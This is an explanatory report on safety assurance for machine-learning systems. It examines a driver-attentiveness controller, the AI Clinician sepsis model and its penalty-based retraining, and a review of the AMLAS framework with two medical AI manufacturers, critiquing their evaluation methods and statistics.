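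Controllers for the driver system had to keep expected risk to a score of at most 100 and expected nuisance to at most 6,000 over a 45-minute journey. No controller designed as if the network were always right met both limits. Accounting for the network's errors gave better controllers, and the confidence check helped much more than the check on small changes. Running both checks took about 0.11 seconds per prediction, compared with the 30 seconds that a United Nations regulation allows for establishing that a driver is unavailable.

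Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check can never make the best available controller worse. The proof assumes that engineers know the error rates exactly. In practice, each check divides the same test data into smaller groups, which makes the error rates less certain.

DeepDECS guarantees that a controller meets its limits if the model and error rates are right. But the limits apply to the average journey, so risk on some journeys could be much higher, as in the delivery-vehicle example. The risk score also isn't a crash rate, so a safety case would still need to explain why a score of 100 is safe enough.

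The model also depends on how drivers respond to alerts. In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) planned to evaluate the complete system in a driving simulator and to develop controllers that tolerate differences in driver behaviour. The 2024 results come from recorded driver data and model calculations, so they can't show whether the alerts would keep real drivers attentive.

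### When the error rates change

In the invented example, suppose the designers accept wrong handovers at up to 3% of requests. The car meets the limit in testing, at 2%. After release, sunglasses might make it harder for the network to spot unready drivers, or drivers might pay less attention as they come to trust the car:

| Situation | Drivers not ready | Unready drivers judged ready | Wrong handovers |
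|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Network gets worse | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Drivers pay less attention | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Both | 40% | 30% | 12% |

In the third row, the car breaks its limit even though the network is as accurate for each kind of driver as before. The controller follows the same rules in every row, and the original calculation is still mathematically correct, but it no longer describes the car on the road.

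Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of an outdoor vision system that was trained in summer and then has to work in snow. They propose monitoring conditions during use and repeating the calculation with new data when conditions change. A car could collect some of this data by measuring how quickly drivers respond when it hands over. But it would collect little data on drivers it classified as unready, because it wouldn't hand over to them.

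The DeepDECS model assumes that, given the driver's true state, each of the network's errors is independent of the last. If errors cluster, as with the stop-sign detector, the model's results can be wrong even when the error rates are unchanged. If the car in the example waited for two "ready" answers in a row, independent errors would cut wrong handovers from 2% to 0.2%, but the rate would stay at 2% if the network consistently misjudged certain people.

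Repeated errors seem likely because some of the network's inputs, such as the driver's gender and questionnaire answers, don't change during a journey. Engineers could add a memory of earlier errors to the model, but they would need test data from complete journeys to set the probabilities.

### Connecting the results to SACE

SafeSCAD's work would fit best into stage 7 of SACE, which covers control passing between a machine and a person. The network would need its own AMLAS case, and the claim that the test data represent real drivers would need separate evidence. The project built neither a SACE nor an AMLAS safety case.

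Outside the demonstrator programme, York helped prepare HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), a set of recommendations on low-speed automated vehicles commissioned by the UK Department for Transport. The recommendations cover a whole category of vehicles, but establishing whether SACE is practical for carmakers would take a completed SACE safety case for a particular car or shuttle, detailed enough for outsiders to check, as SMIRK's is.

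## Sepsis treatment advice tested on hospital records

Researchers applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program that suggests drug doses for sepsis. They tested its advice on the records of patients whom doctors had already treated because, unlike dangerous driving situations, sepsis can't be simulated well enough to test a treatment. They could count how often the program's advice broke a safety rule, but couldn't see what would have happened to a patient who received that advice.

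### Fluids and vasopressors

In sepsis, the body responds abnormally to an infection and its organs begin to fail. Blood pressure often drops, so the organs get too little oxygen. Besides treating the infection, doctors can give fluids through a vein to add volume to the blood, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels.

*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure (MAP) above 65 millimetres of mercury. They give fluids until these bring no further improvement, then start vasopressors if the pressure is still too low. But a single target probably doesn't suit every patient, and doctors still disagree about the balance between fluids and vasopressors. Too little treatment can starve the organs of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body, and too much vasopressor can raise the pressure enough to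 cause bleeding or a stroke.

Nobody can look up the correct dose for a sepsis patient, even after treatment, in the way a tester can check whether a road had a stop sign. The AI Clinician's developers therefore needed another standard for judging its advice.

### Learning from doctors' decisions

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used survival as that standard. They took records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a single teaching hospital in Boston. They divided each record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 patient states, using measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

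In reinforcement learning, a reward is a score for a good or bad result. Here, the reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if the patient died. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The software estimated from the records how each action changed a patient's chances of moving from one state to another, then searched for the policy with the highest expected reward.

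Trying out an unproven policy on patients would have been unethical, so the team used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would perform from records of decisions made under another. Their method, weighted importance sampling, averages the recorded rewards but gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI policy would have done:

estimated value = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

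Gᵢ is the reward for patient i. For each dose the patient received, the software divides the probability that the AI policy would choose it by the probability that doctors would. The weight wᵢ is the product of these ratios.

The weights become very uneven when treatment involves many decisions. The records averaged about 14 blocks per patient, and the test set had 3,417 patients. If the AI policy and the doctor had an independent 60% chance of agreeing in each block, they would agree in all 14 for about 0.08% of patients (0.6¹⁴), or fewer than three of the 3,417. Researchers can soften the policy so that partial matches also count, but a few patients may still dominate the result.

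By this measure, the AI policy did better than doctors. In a separate set of hospital records, mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's advice. But severe illness could explain that pattern, because the sickest patients may receive unusual doses and die more often. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) note another limit in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The comparison averages each patient's dose differences, so a patient who first received a litre more fluid than advised and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

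### Four hazardous scenarios

The safety study was one of the York programme's demonstrator projects with Imperial College London, where the AI Clinician originated. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the York researcher Yan Jia identified a hazard in the AI Clinician's design, which included no fixed rules to stop the system from recommending something obviously dangerous.

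Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried to address that hazard with parts of AMLAS, concentrating on deriving safety requirements and using them in model learning. Experts had not reached a consensus on correct treatment, so clinicians drew on published research and their own judgement to describe four cases of extreme under- or overdosing to avoid.

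| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 (3%) | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg per kg of body weight per minute) | 118,869 (12%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 (under 0.1%) | 356 (54%) |
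| D | MAP of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 (37%) |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough sign of how much fluid the circulation holds. Percentages in the fourth column are of all 984,269 decision points, and those in the last column are of the decision points that met the scenario's condition.

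Festor and colleagues did not cover the AMLAS stages on data management and deployment. They refer readers to the 2018 paper for the data, and think field testing should wait until more work has been done on past records. Omitting data management matters because that stage covers whether the data are relevant to the intended setting. The MIMIC-III records come from American patients treated between 2001 and 2012, so a British hospital would need evidence that their treatment is a sound basis for advice today.

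### Retraining with penalties

To retrain the model, the team subtracted 30 points for every recorded decision that matched one of the four scenarios. The team found by trial and error that 30 was enough to change the policy. It then used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from recorded sequences of decisions.

| Who made the decision | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points | Change from clinicians | Estimated policy value |
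|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | – | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | −6.6% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | −11.9% | 90 |

The original model made significantly fewer unsafe recommendations than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C wasn't statistically significant. The team repeated these comparisons over a range of blood-pressure limits, which strengthens the result because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high pressure.

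The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the published total. Overlap could explain the difference, since one decision can belong to two scenarios, but a difference of exactly 1,000 may also come from an error in the published figures.

The improvement is modest. The retrained model still made 18,929 recommendations of the kind Festor and colleagues call "obviously" dangerous. The team reports that the model did better than clinicians in every scenario, so scenarios B, C and D can account for at most 6,859 of these recommendations, which leaves at least 12,070 in scenario A. The retrained model therefore recommended almost no treatment at at least 41% of the decision points with very low blood pressure.

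A likely reason is that the model groups patients into states. If one state contains patients with pressures of both 50 and 70, the model gives them all the same advice, and a penalty can change that advice only for the whole group.

A penalty is also a weak safety requirement, because the model can still choose a penalised action if the expected reward is high enough. Ordinary software could block all four decisions, because each rule depends only on recorded measurements and the proposed dose. A fixed block would be wrong for patients with a good reason for unusual treatment, but the software could warn the doctor instead.

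The size of the penalty also needs justification. If the team kept the original rewards, seven penalised decisions would subtract 210 points, more than the 200-point difference between a patient's survival and death. AMLAS also calls for measurable requirements, but the team set no maximum rate of unsafe recommendations. It compared the model with clinicians, which is a weak standard where clinicians made the "unsafe" choice more than half the time.

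The team judged the retrained model on the same four scenarios used to penalise it, and counted the unsafe decisions in the training data. The result is good evidence that the penalties changed the model's behaviour as intended, but much weaker evidence that its advice became safer overall. In the SMIRK pedestrian-braking project, the problem with the construction worker appeared only in data that the developers had never seen. A comparable test of the sepsis model would use new patients and hazards outside the four scenarios, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone with heart failure. Festor and colleagues list that hazard among those a finished system should also cover.

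### When an "unsafe" decision may be right

Some decisions that the team counted as unsafe were probably good care. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure, so correct treatment could fall into scenario B. Dying patients may receive little treatment because they or their families have chosen comfort over intervention. The team tried to exclude such patients but accepts that some remained. Those patients would raise the clinicians' count of unsafe decisions, and the model could learn from their records to leave low blood pressure untreated.

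The team also trained a separate model to find which patient characteristics were associated with unsafe decisions. In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to withhold treatment from patients with less organ failure, lower lactate (a sign that organs are getting enough oxygen) and no sedation. They may have knowingly tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. In scenario D, clinicians were more likely to give large doses of fluid to patients with low urine output. This is common practice, although it may be harmful and fail to help the kidneys. These patterns suggest that scenario D captures more real mistakes than scenario A, but scenario A accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions.

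Scenarios C and D also depend on central venous pressure, which Festor and colleagues call a poor proxy for a patient's fluid status but the closest one in the data. Records of total fluid are also incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that staff cannot record electronically. An AI system may then recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

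The team replies that its choice of scenarios may look arbitrary but followed a clear principle, which was to cover too much and too little of each drug. Clinicians refined the definitions several times, within the limits of the data. This is a reasonable start when experts disagree about the best treatment. But clinicians would have to review a sample of complete patient records to find out how many of the flagged decisions were real errors.

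### Why a million decisions is a smaller sample than it looks

The significance tests treat decisions as independent. But 984,269 decision points come to about 58 for each of the 17,083 patients in the original study, if the team used the same group. A patient whose doctor tolerates low blood pressure at noon will often have the same doctor, condition and treatment an hour later, so decisions about the same patient are likely to be related.

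If each patient contributes m decisions with a correlation of ρ between them, N decisions carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In scenario C, the difference would have to be about five percentage points to be statistically significant if the 661 decisions were independent. If they instead came from 110 patients with six decisions each, and doctors never changed their approach to a patient, the effective sample would be 110 and the difference would have to be about 13 points. The non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the AI Clinician and the doctors were equally safe in scenario C. In the other scenarios, the published tests understate the uncertainty.

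The tests also treat the AI's and the clinicians' decisions as two separate samples, although both concern the same patients at the same moments. A better analysis would compare the decisions in pairs and resample whole patients instead of individual decisions.

### What the policy value can't show

Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining improved safety without significantly reducing performance, although the estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90. They expected a fall because the new scoring system subtracts points for unsafe decisions, so the same treatment can score lower than before. That explanation is sound, but it also means the two values don't show whether more or fewer patients would survive. The team could have separated the effect of the new scoring system from any change in survival by scoring both policies on survival alone.

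The values themselves are hard to believe. With 100 points for survival, minus 100 for death and no other adjustments, a policy's value implies a death rate:

death rate = (100 − value) / 200

About 22.5% of patients in the original data died, which corresponds to a value of 55. The clinicians' value of 0 would mean that half the patients died, and the original AI Clinician's 99.5 would mean that only one in 400 died. This conversion is rough because the team may have scaled its rewards differently. Even so, better doses of two treatments could hardly prevent nearly every death from sepsis, so the problem is probably in the evaluation method.

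Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) had questioned that method three years earlier in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in the 2018 results, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone usually scored higher than the doctors' real treatment. They argued that the method gives almost no weight to a difficult case if the AI's choices differ from the doctor's, so deaths among the sickest patients lower the doctors' score but barely affect the AI's.

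Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy scores well because the method discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They said the AI policy can't benefit in this way because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. Their reply makes it unlikely that the AI Clinician scored well simply by withholding treatment, but it also confirms that the method can rank a dangerous policy above real care.

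They also reported that in 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment that the AI Clinician suggests. They offered this as evidence that the program avoids rare treatments. But in the other 237 states, 5% of patients or fewer had received it, so the records contain little evidence about how well the advice would work there.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician and described a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that the example involved one patient and a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They also said it was very unusual that the patient's doctors had tolerated such low pressure.

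The 2022 safety study is better evidence on this point, and it supports the critics' concern. The calculation used above for the retrained model shows that the original AI Clinician recommended almost no treatment at 45% or more of the decision points in scenario A. The doctors in the records did the same at 54%.

### York's earlier study of sudden dose changes

Before the AI Clinician project, York researchers used safety analysis to change how a different sepsis model learned. They published a short account in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) and a full one in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021). The work began before York published AMLAS and followed its own method.

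The team adapted a model from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) and described the full clinical process around it. A doctor first decides on a dose, then sees the model's recommendation, then makes the final decision. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through this process with a set of prompts, such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". They identified six hazards in giving vasopressors and studied one of them, a sudden large change in dose, in detail. Vasopressors act within minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

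The team listed 19 possible causes of this hazard, including a faulty pump, a nurse's calculation error and a doctor who trusts the model too much. Five causes lay in the model's design or training, and the team derived safety requirements from these. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice.

The original model didn't meet it, so the team made two changes. It gave the model information about the change from the previous dose, and it added a penalty to the training formula for any change above 0.75 µg/kg/min:

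penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty affects training. The team then compared the models with clinicians on 2,160 test patients.

| Policy | Patients with a sudden large change | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Retrained model | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

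This is a much larger improvement than in the AI Clinician study, and the team measured it on patients who weren't in the training data. But they used the same test patients to find the problem and check the solution. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, but they never defined "close", and the retrained model still made sudden changes for nearly three times as many patients as clinicians did.

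The 0.75 limit also misses some large dose changes. The model chooses among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from zero to the highest dose is a change of 0.786 and counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to the highest dose is a change of 0.746 and doesn't count. A model could avoid the penalty by recommending a very small dose first. The team's plots show smoother dosing in general, so this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but a count of all large jumps would have been more convincing.

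The York study covers more of the surrounding clinical process than the AI Clinician study and includes a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. The safety case is incomplete because it doesn't yet include arguments about fluids or the other five vasopressor hazards. The AI Clinician's four scenarios each test one decision at a time, so a policy could pass all four and still make sudden, large dose changes.

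### Revisions and criticism up to 2026

Later researchers have worked on several of these weaknesses, including the four-hour block. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours, and Jeter and colleagues warned that a model might be given only a normal average and a dose of vasopressor, and learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and said later versions might use shorter blocks. The 58 decision points per patient in the 2022 study would be consistent with one-hour blocks.

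The advice also doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) adds confidence bounds to a model's evaluations of treatments, so that doctors could see which recommendations have little support in the data. Festor and colleagues also suggest combining uncertainty estimates with their safety penalties. This would help most in patient states where doctors rarely gave the treatment that the AI Clinician recommends.

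Rewards are still hard to design. *TECM* (2025), a study of the blood-thinning drug heparin in sepsis after surgery, argues that medical models need more than a reward for the final outcome. The 30-point penalties were an early step towards this. But Komorowski and colleagues had good reason to rely on survival, because treatments that improve short-term measures such as blood pressure or urine output have sometimes led to more deaths. Each intermediate reward or penalty therefore needs evidence that it leads to better outcomes.

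*ICU-Sepsis* (2024) turns MIMIC-III data into a standard test problem for reinforcement-learning algorithms. The paper repeats York's warning about sudden dose changes and says researchers should not use the test problem to draw conclusions about treating real patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) provides code for a version of the AI Clinician that uses the newer MIMIC-IV database. Newer records may reflect current practice better, but they can't show what would have happened under a different treatment.

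The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still describes most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. It supports using AI to assist doctors for now, but calls for stronger evidence before any system treats patients unsupervised. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) again evaluates a model on past records, but adds a survey on how the model's advice affects treatment decisions. By 2026, the AI Clinician's developers had also moved on to experiments with doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit.

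## What medical AI manufacturers said about AMLAS

The AI Clinician is a research program, but companies that sell medical AI also have to satisfy regulators, install their products in hospitals and keep them working safely afterwards. A York demonstrator project called SAFR asked two such companies what they thought of AMLAS. Shakir Laher led the review from NHS Digital, which then ran national IT services for England's health service. The University of York's *Supporting technology adopters to assure the safety of the autonomous systems* lists the British Standards Institution and Human Factors Everywhere as the other partners.

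According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)*, the team asked what published research could support the regulation of medical AI, whether healthcare needed its own version of AMLAS, and whether AMLAS worked on real healthcare products. In the review, which mostly answers the second question, the team concluded that healthcare needed a supplement to AMLAS but not a separate method. York's project page still describes a case study on the third question as being finalised.

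### Two companies and six hours of workshops

For their *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) approached only companies that were deploying their products or ready to do so. Each company answered questions on every stage of AMLAS in three one-hour online workshops, and answered some later in writing. They appear in the review as Manufacturers A and B, but their products match those of Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator, which together employed three of the six authors.

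Kheiron's software, Mia, checks mammograms for signs of cancer. Two people normally read each British screening mammogram, and Mia would replace the second reader. Health Navigator's model predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care, and the company's staff then coach those patients to manage their health.

The other three authors came from NHS Digital and York. One of them, Ibrahim Habli, helped write AMLAS, and the programme that produced AMLAS funded the work. The questions may also have encouraged agreement. One was whether the company agreed that an AMLAS rule was a sensible approach. Health Navigator said yes, while Kheiron described its own testing without saying whether it agreed.

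Neither company built an AMLAS safety case for the review. Both were confident that they could complete the first of the six stages, but this was only a prediction. The problems the review reports are more convincing than its praise, because neither the companies nor York had much reason to exaggerate the problems.

| AMLAS stage | What the companies already did or accepted | Where their practice differed | Gaps they or the researchers saw in AMLAS |
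|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Accepted that safety analysis starts with the whole system | Judged the model mainly by its yes-or-no output and performance scores | Where to involve clinicians |
| 2. Requirements | Used measures of performance and robustness | Did not explicitly derive them from system safety requirements | Interpretability and explainability |
| 3. Data | Kept some data out of training | Set no explicit safety requirements for the data | Where data drift belongs |
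| 4. Learning | Tested and improved models repeatedly | Treated good scores as evidence of safety | Reasons for choosing each metric |
| 5. Verification | Tested models on unseen data | None reported | Checks on particular groups of patients |
| 6. Deployment | Tested the product in its clinical setting and tracked changes | Wanted software to complete most of the logs | Monitoring, later changes and the hospital's role |

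### Performance scores in place of safety requirements

The companies chose performance targets and then reasoned about what those meant for safety, rather than deriving the model's requirements from hazards. For example, they noted that a missed case could harm a patient.

Kheiron measured how many women the software would recall for further tests at each hospital, how many cancers it detected, its sensitivity (the share of cancers it found) and its specificity (the share of healthy women it correctly cleared). Health Navigator wanted an "area under the curve" above 0.80, similar performance across patient groups, and no missed patients among those who later suffered extreme events such as death.

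Kheiron told the researchers that better performance was hard to separate from better safety, because a more accurate decision is a safer one. It added that safety also depends on the wider system, which the company addressed through its deployment methods and workflows.

Double reading shows how much the wider system matters. *Mia®*, a set of slides by Brackstone (2022) of Kheiron, describes a process in which a decision stands if the radiologist and the software agree, and another reader decides if they disagree. Suppose the radiologist and the software each miss 20 of every 100 cancers. Both will miss about four if their errors are independent, but 20 if they miss the same cancers. The software's sensitivity is 80% either way, so a requirement derived from the hazard would limit the cancers that both readers miss, and testers would have to measure how well the software finds the cancers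 that radiologists overlook.

Health Navigator's target of no missed deaths has the same problem as SMIRK's perfect record on shapes. Even if the model flagged all 100 patients who died in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. A model could also meet the target by flagging every patient, so the target needs a limit on false alarms too.

Brackstone's slides list compliance with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, so the companies didn't necessarily ignore hazards. Laher and colleagues also stress that a difference from AMLAS doesn't imply a breach of regulations. But the companies didn't explicitly link the hazards to the numbers that engineers tried to improve. York's project page describes AMLAS as closely aligned with actual practice, which seems too generous. The companies' practice matched AMLAS on ordinary machine-learning steps, such as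 splitting data and testing models, but not on this link, the main thing that AMLAS adds.

### How an area under the curve above 0.80 can hide a poor result

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks people. For Health Navigator, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who later needed unplanned care had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

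In this invented example, 1,000 patients will need emergency care in the coming year. Of these, 900 belong to a large group for whom the model has an AUC of 0.85. The other 100 belong to a small group, perhaps people with few medical records, for whom the AUC is only 0.60. If patients who won't need emergency care have the same spread of scores in both groups, then:

overall AUC = 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.825

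The model passes the 0.80 target. The company must then choose a score above which it offers coaching. Suppose it accepts false alarms for 10% of the patients who won't need emergency care, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Group | Patients who will need emergency care | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 516 (57%) | 384 |
| Small | 100 | 18 (18%) | 82 |
| Both | 1,000 | 534 (53%) | 466 |

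The model misses more than four-fifths of the small group, and no one would notice this from the AUC of 0.825 or the overall detection rate of 53%.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, found a similar pattern in a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was about 0.85 and its sensitivity was 47%. The researchers used software to sort 22,281 test images into 15 groups with similar features. In a group associated with men of high body weight, sensitivity was 10% (±10 percentage points). Some of that gap may be chance, since this was the lowest of 15 results. Checking men and morbidly obese patients separately would not have revealed the gap, because sensitivity was 48% for all men and 47% for all morbidly obese patients.

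Health Navigator was aware of the risk, so it also wanted equal performance across patient groups, but this is difficult to achieve. SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency admissions for about 80% of people in Scotland, is a close public parallel to the company's model. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) found that its predicted risks generally matched the real admission rates in each group. But among people who scored below any given cut-off, those over 65 were generally more likely to have an emergency admission than those under 25. Thoma and colleagues argue against forcing the error rates to be equal, because the score would then predict admissions less well overall. A minimum standard for each group would probably be easier to meet and justify than equal performance.

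The 0.80 threshold also needs a justification. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, report an AUC of 0.781 for the version of SPARRA that Scotland has used since 2012 and 0.799 for its successor. Both would narrowly fail Health Navigator's test. AUCs from different populations aren't strictly comparable, but doctors have used a model with an AUC below 0.80 for years, so 0.80 does not by itself separate safe models from unsafe ones.

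### Data from partner hospitals

Both companies got their data from healthcare organisations they worked with. Such data come from the kind of patients the products are for, but they leave out people who don't attend, such as women who have never gone for breast screening.

Neither company had set explicit safety requirements for the relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy of its data. Laher and colleagues think meeting this part of AMLAS would take a change of mindset more than new techniques. A company could, for example, require a minimum number of cancers from each type of mammography machine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* shows why that might matter. It covered 498 machines, the majority of the machines in the UK screening programme, and found that software versions, image settings and radiation doses varied, though it didn't measure the effect on AI.

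Health Navigator trained its model on 75% of its data and kept 25% for "validation and reporting purposes". If engineers used that 25% both to choose a model and to report its performance, the reported figure would probably be too high. Both companies agreed with the AMLAS rule that developers should not see the verification data, but Health Navigator warned that extra data might be hard to get.

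The workshops didn't settle where data drift belongs in AMLAS. Drift is a change between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It is hard to place among the four properties because they describe a data set at one moment, and data that are relevant at release may not be relevant two years later.

Drift is a practical concern in breast screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography software on past images and then ran it at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the software's decision threshold.

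Kheiron's answer was to run its model at every new hospital and recalibrate it if necessary. This is a sensible precaution, as long as the company checks the new calibration on images it didn't use for recalibrating.

### Verification, deployment and workload

Laher and colleagues report no differences between AMLAS and the companies' practice at the verification stage. This too seems generous, because without explicitly derived ML safety requirements, the companies could verify only that their models met performance targets the companies had set themselves. Both relied on testing rather than mathematical proof. Health Navigator suggested also testing models for bias against disadvantaged groups, which could catch the problem in the AUC example.

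The companies differed most at deployment. Health Navigator uses its own model, but Kheiron installs its product in hospitals it does not run. Kheiron planned to release a fixed version of the model, monitor it, and have a team from several disciplines approve any change that affected the safety of the wider system. It was also preparing a safety case under DCB0129, the NHS standard for makers of health software, and had told hospitals to complete the matching standard for users, DCB0160.

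AMLAS, by contrast, gives most of the responsibility for deployment to the manufacturer and doesn't explicitly involve the hospital. The researchers also wanted extra stages for routine monitoring and later changes to the model, because the sixth stage covers them too briefly.

Health Navigator was concerned that machine-learning engineers, who want to deploy models, could see safety as extra work that takes them away from their core role. AMLAS recommends using a model development log for safety, but neither company did so. Health Navigator proposed a lighter version, in which engineers mark the steps that most affect the model's performance and log only changes to those steps. This would save time, but engineers might not log a change that hurts a small group of patients and barely affects average performance. Laher and colleagues suggest linking each logged change to the safety requirements,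 which would help if there were a requirement for each patient group.

Intellectual property could also limit what outsiders learn. Kheiron said regulatory requirements had influenced the trade-offs it made between models, but it couldn't reveal much more. These decisions belong in the model development log, so an independent reviewer might need confidential access to it.

The researchers propose that developers use their safety arguments to explain why they chose each metric and show where clinicians contributed. The results include no comments from either company on Goal Structuring Notation, so the review doesn't show whether manufacturers find the diagrams useful.

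### What the healthcare supplement added

After the review, NHS Digital published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which manufacturers are meant to read alongside AMLAS. The supplementary guidance addresses most of the complaints.

| Complaint | What NHS Digital added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies didn't link requirements to hazards | Six techniques for finding hazards before stage 1 | A worked example from a hazard to a metric |
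| The role of clinicians was unclear | Six activities or documents, in stages 1, 2, 3 and 6, that would benefit from their input | Their role in choosing and verifying the model |
| Companies treated good scores as safety | A warning that high scores can hide failures on rare conditions, and advice to justify every metric | How to set a threshold |
| AMLAS named only performance and robustness | Advice to consider interpretability and explainability case by case | How to test for them |
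| Data drift had no clear place | A drift requirement set in stage 2 and met in stage 6 | How much drift is acceptable |
| AMLAS didn't mention bias explicitly | Advice to consider bias under all four data properties | Separate verification results for each patient group |
| AMLAS said little about monitoring and changes | Advice that manufacturers and hospitals agree who does what | Separate stages for this work |
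| Logs took too much time, and verification data were scarce | Nothing specific | Both problems |

The treatment of drift is probably the best improvement, because it makes drift a requirement on the model in use instead of another property of the training data. But the supplement is inconsistent about where the supporting evidence belongs in the stage 6 argument, placing it at S6.2 in a table and at S6.4 in the text.

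The advice on hazards addresses the companies' main weakness, but it only lists techniques. One of them, HAZOP, involves examining how each step of a process could depart from its intended design. For Mia, a team might ask what happens if the second reading arrives late or belongs to another patient. Engineers would still have to work out how to turn each answer into a limit on the model.

NHS Digital recommends that hospitals and manufacturers divide responsibility clearly. The manufacturer knows the technology, but hospital staff know the clinical pathway and use the product every day. If a manufacturer says it can install and monitor the product safely without the hospital's input, someone should ask for evidence. The two sides should also agree how to monitor the model, who manages changes, and what to do if its performance deteriorates. The manufacturer should define the intended use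 and its limits from the start, so that the product isn't gradually extended to tasks it wasn't built for.

This advice is useful, but it is written for manufacturers, and the supplement has no checklist for hospitals. Under current NHS guidance, however, hospitals can request the manufacturer's safety case report, and they are responsible for completing DCB0160.

### The supplement's status in 2026

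NHS Digital became part of NHS England in February 2023, and the supplement's last edit is dated 2 February 2023. The supplement still appears in a July 2026 copy of the NHS Digital website. Its general advice remains useful, but it refers to numbered parts of the 2021 AMLAS text. Paterson and colleagues reorganised the deployment stage in 2025, so anyone using the newer version would have to match up the references.

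*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) notes that the mandatory standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, still don't define how a safety case should provide evidence about model drift or interpretability. The companies and researchers had discussed both subjects in 2022.

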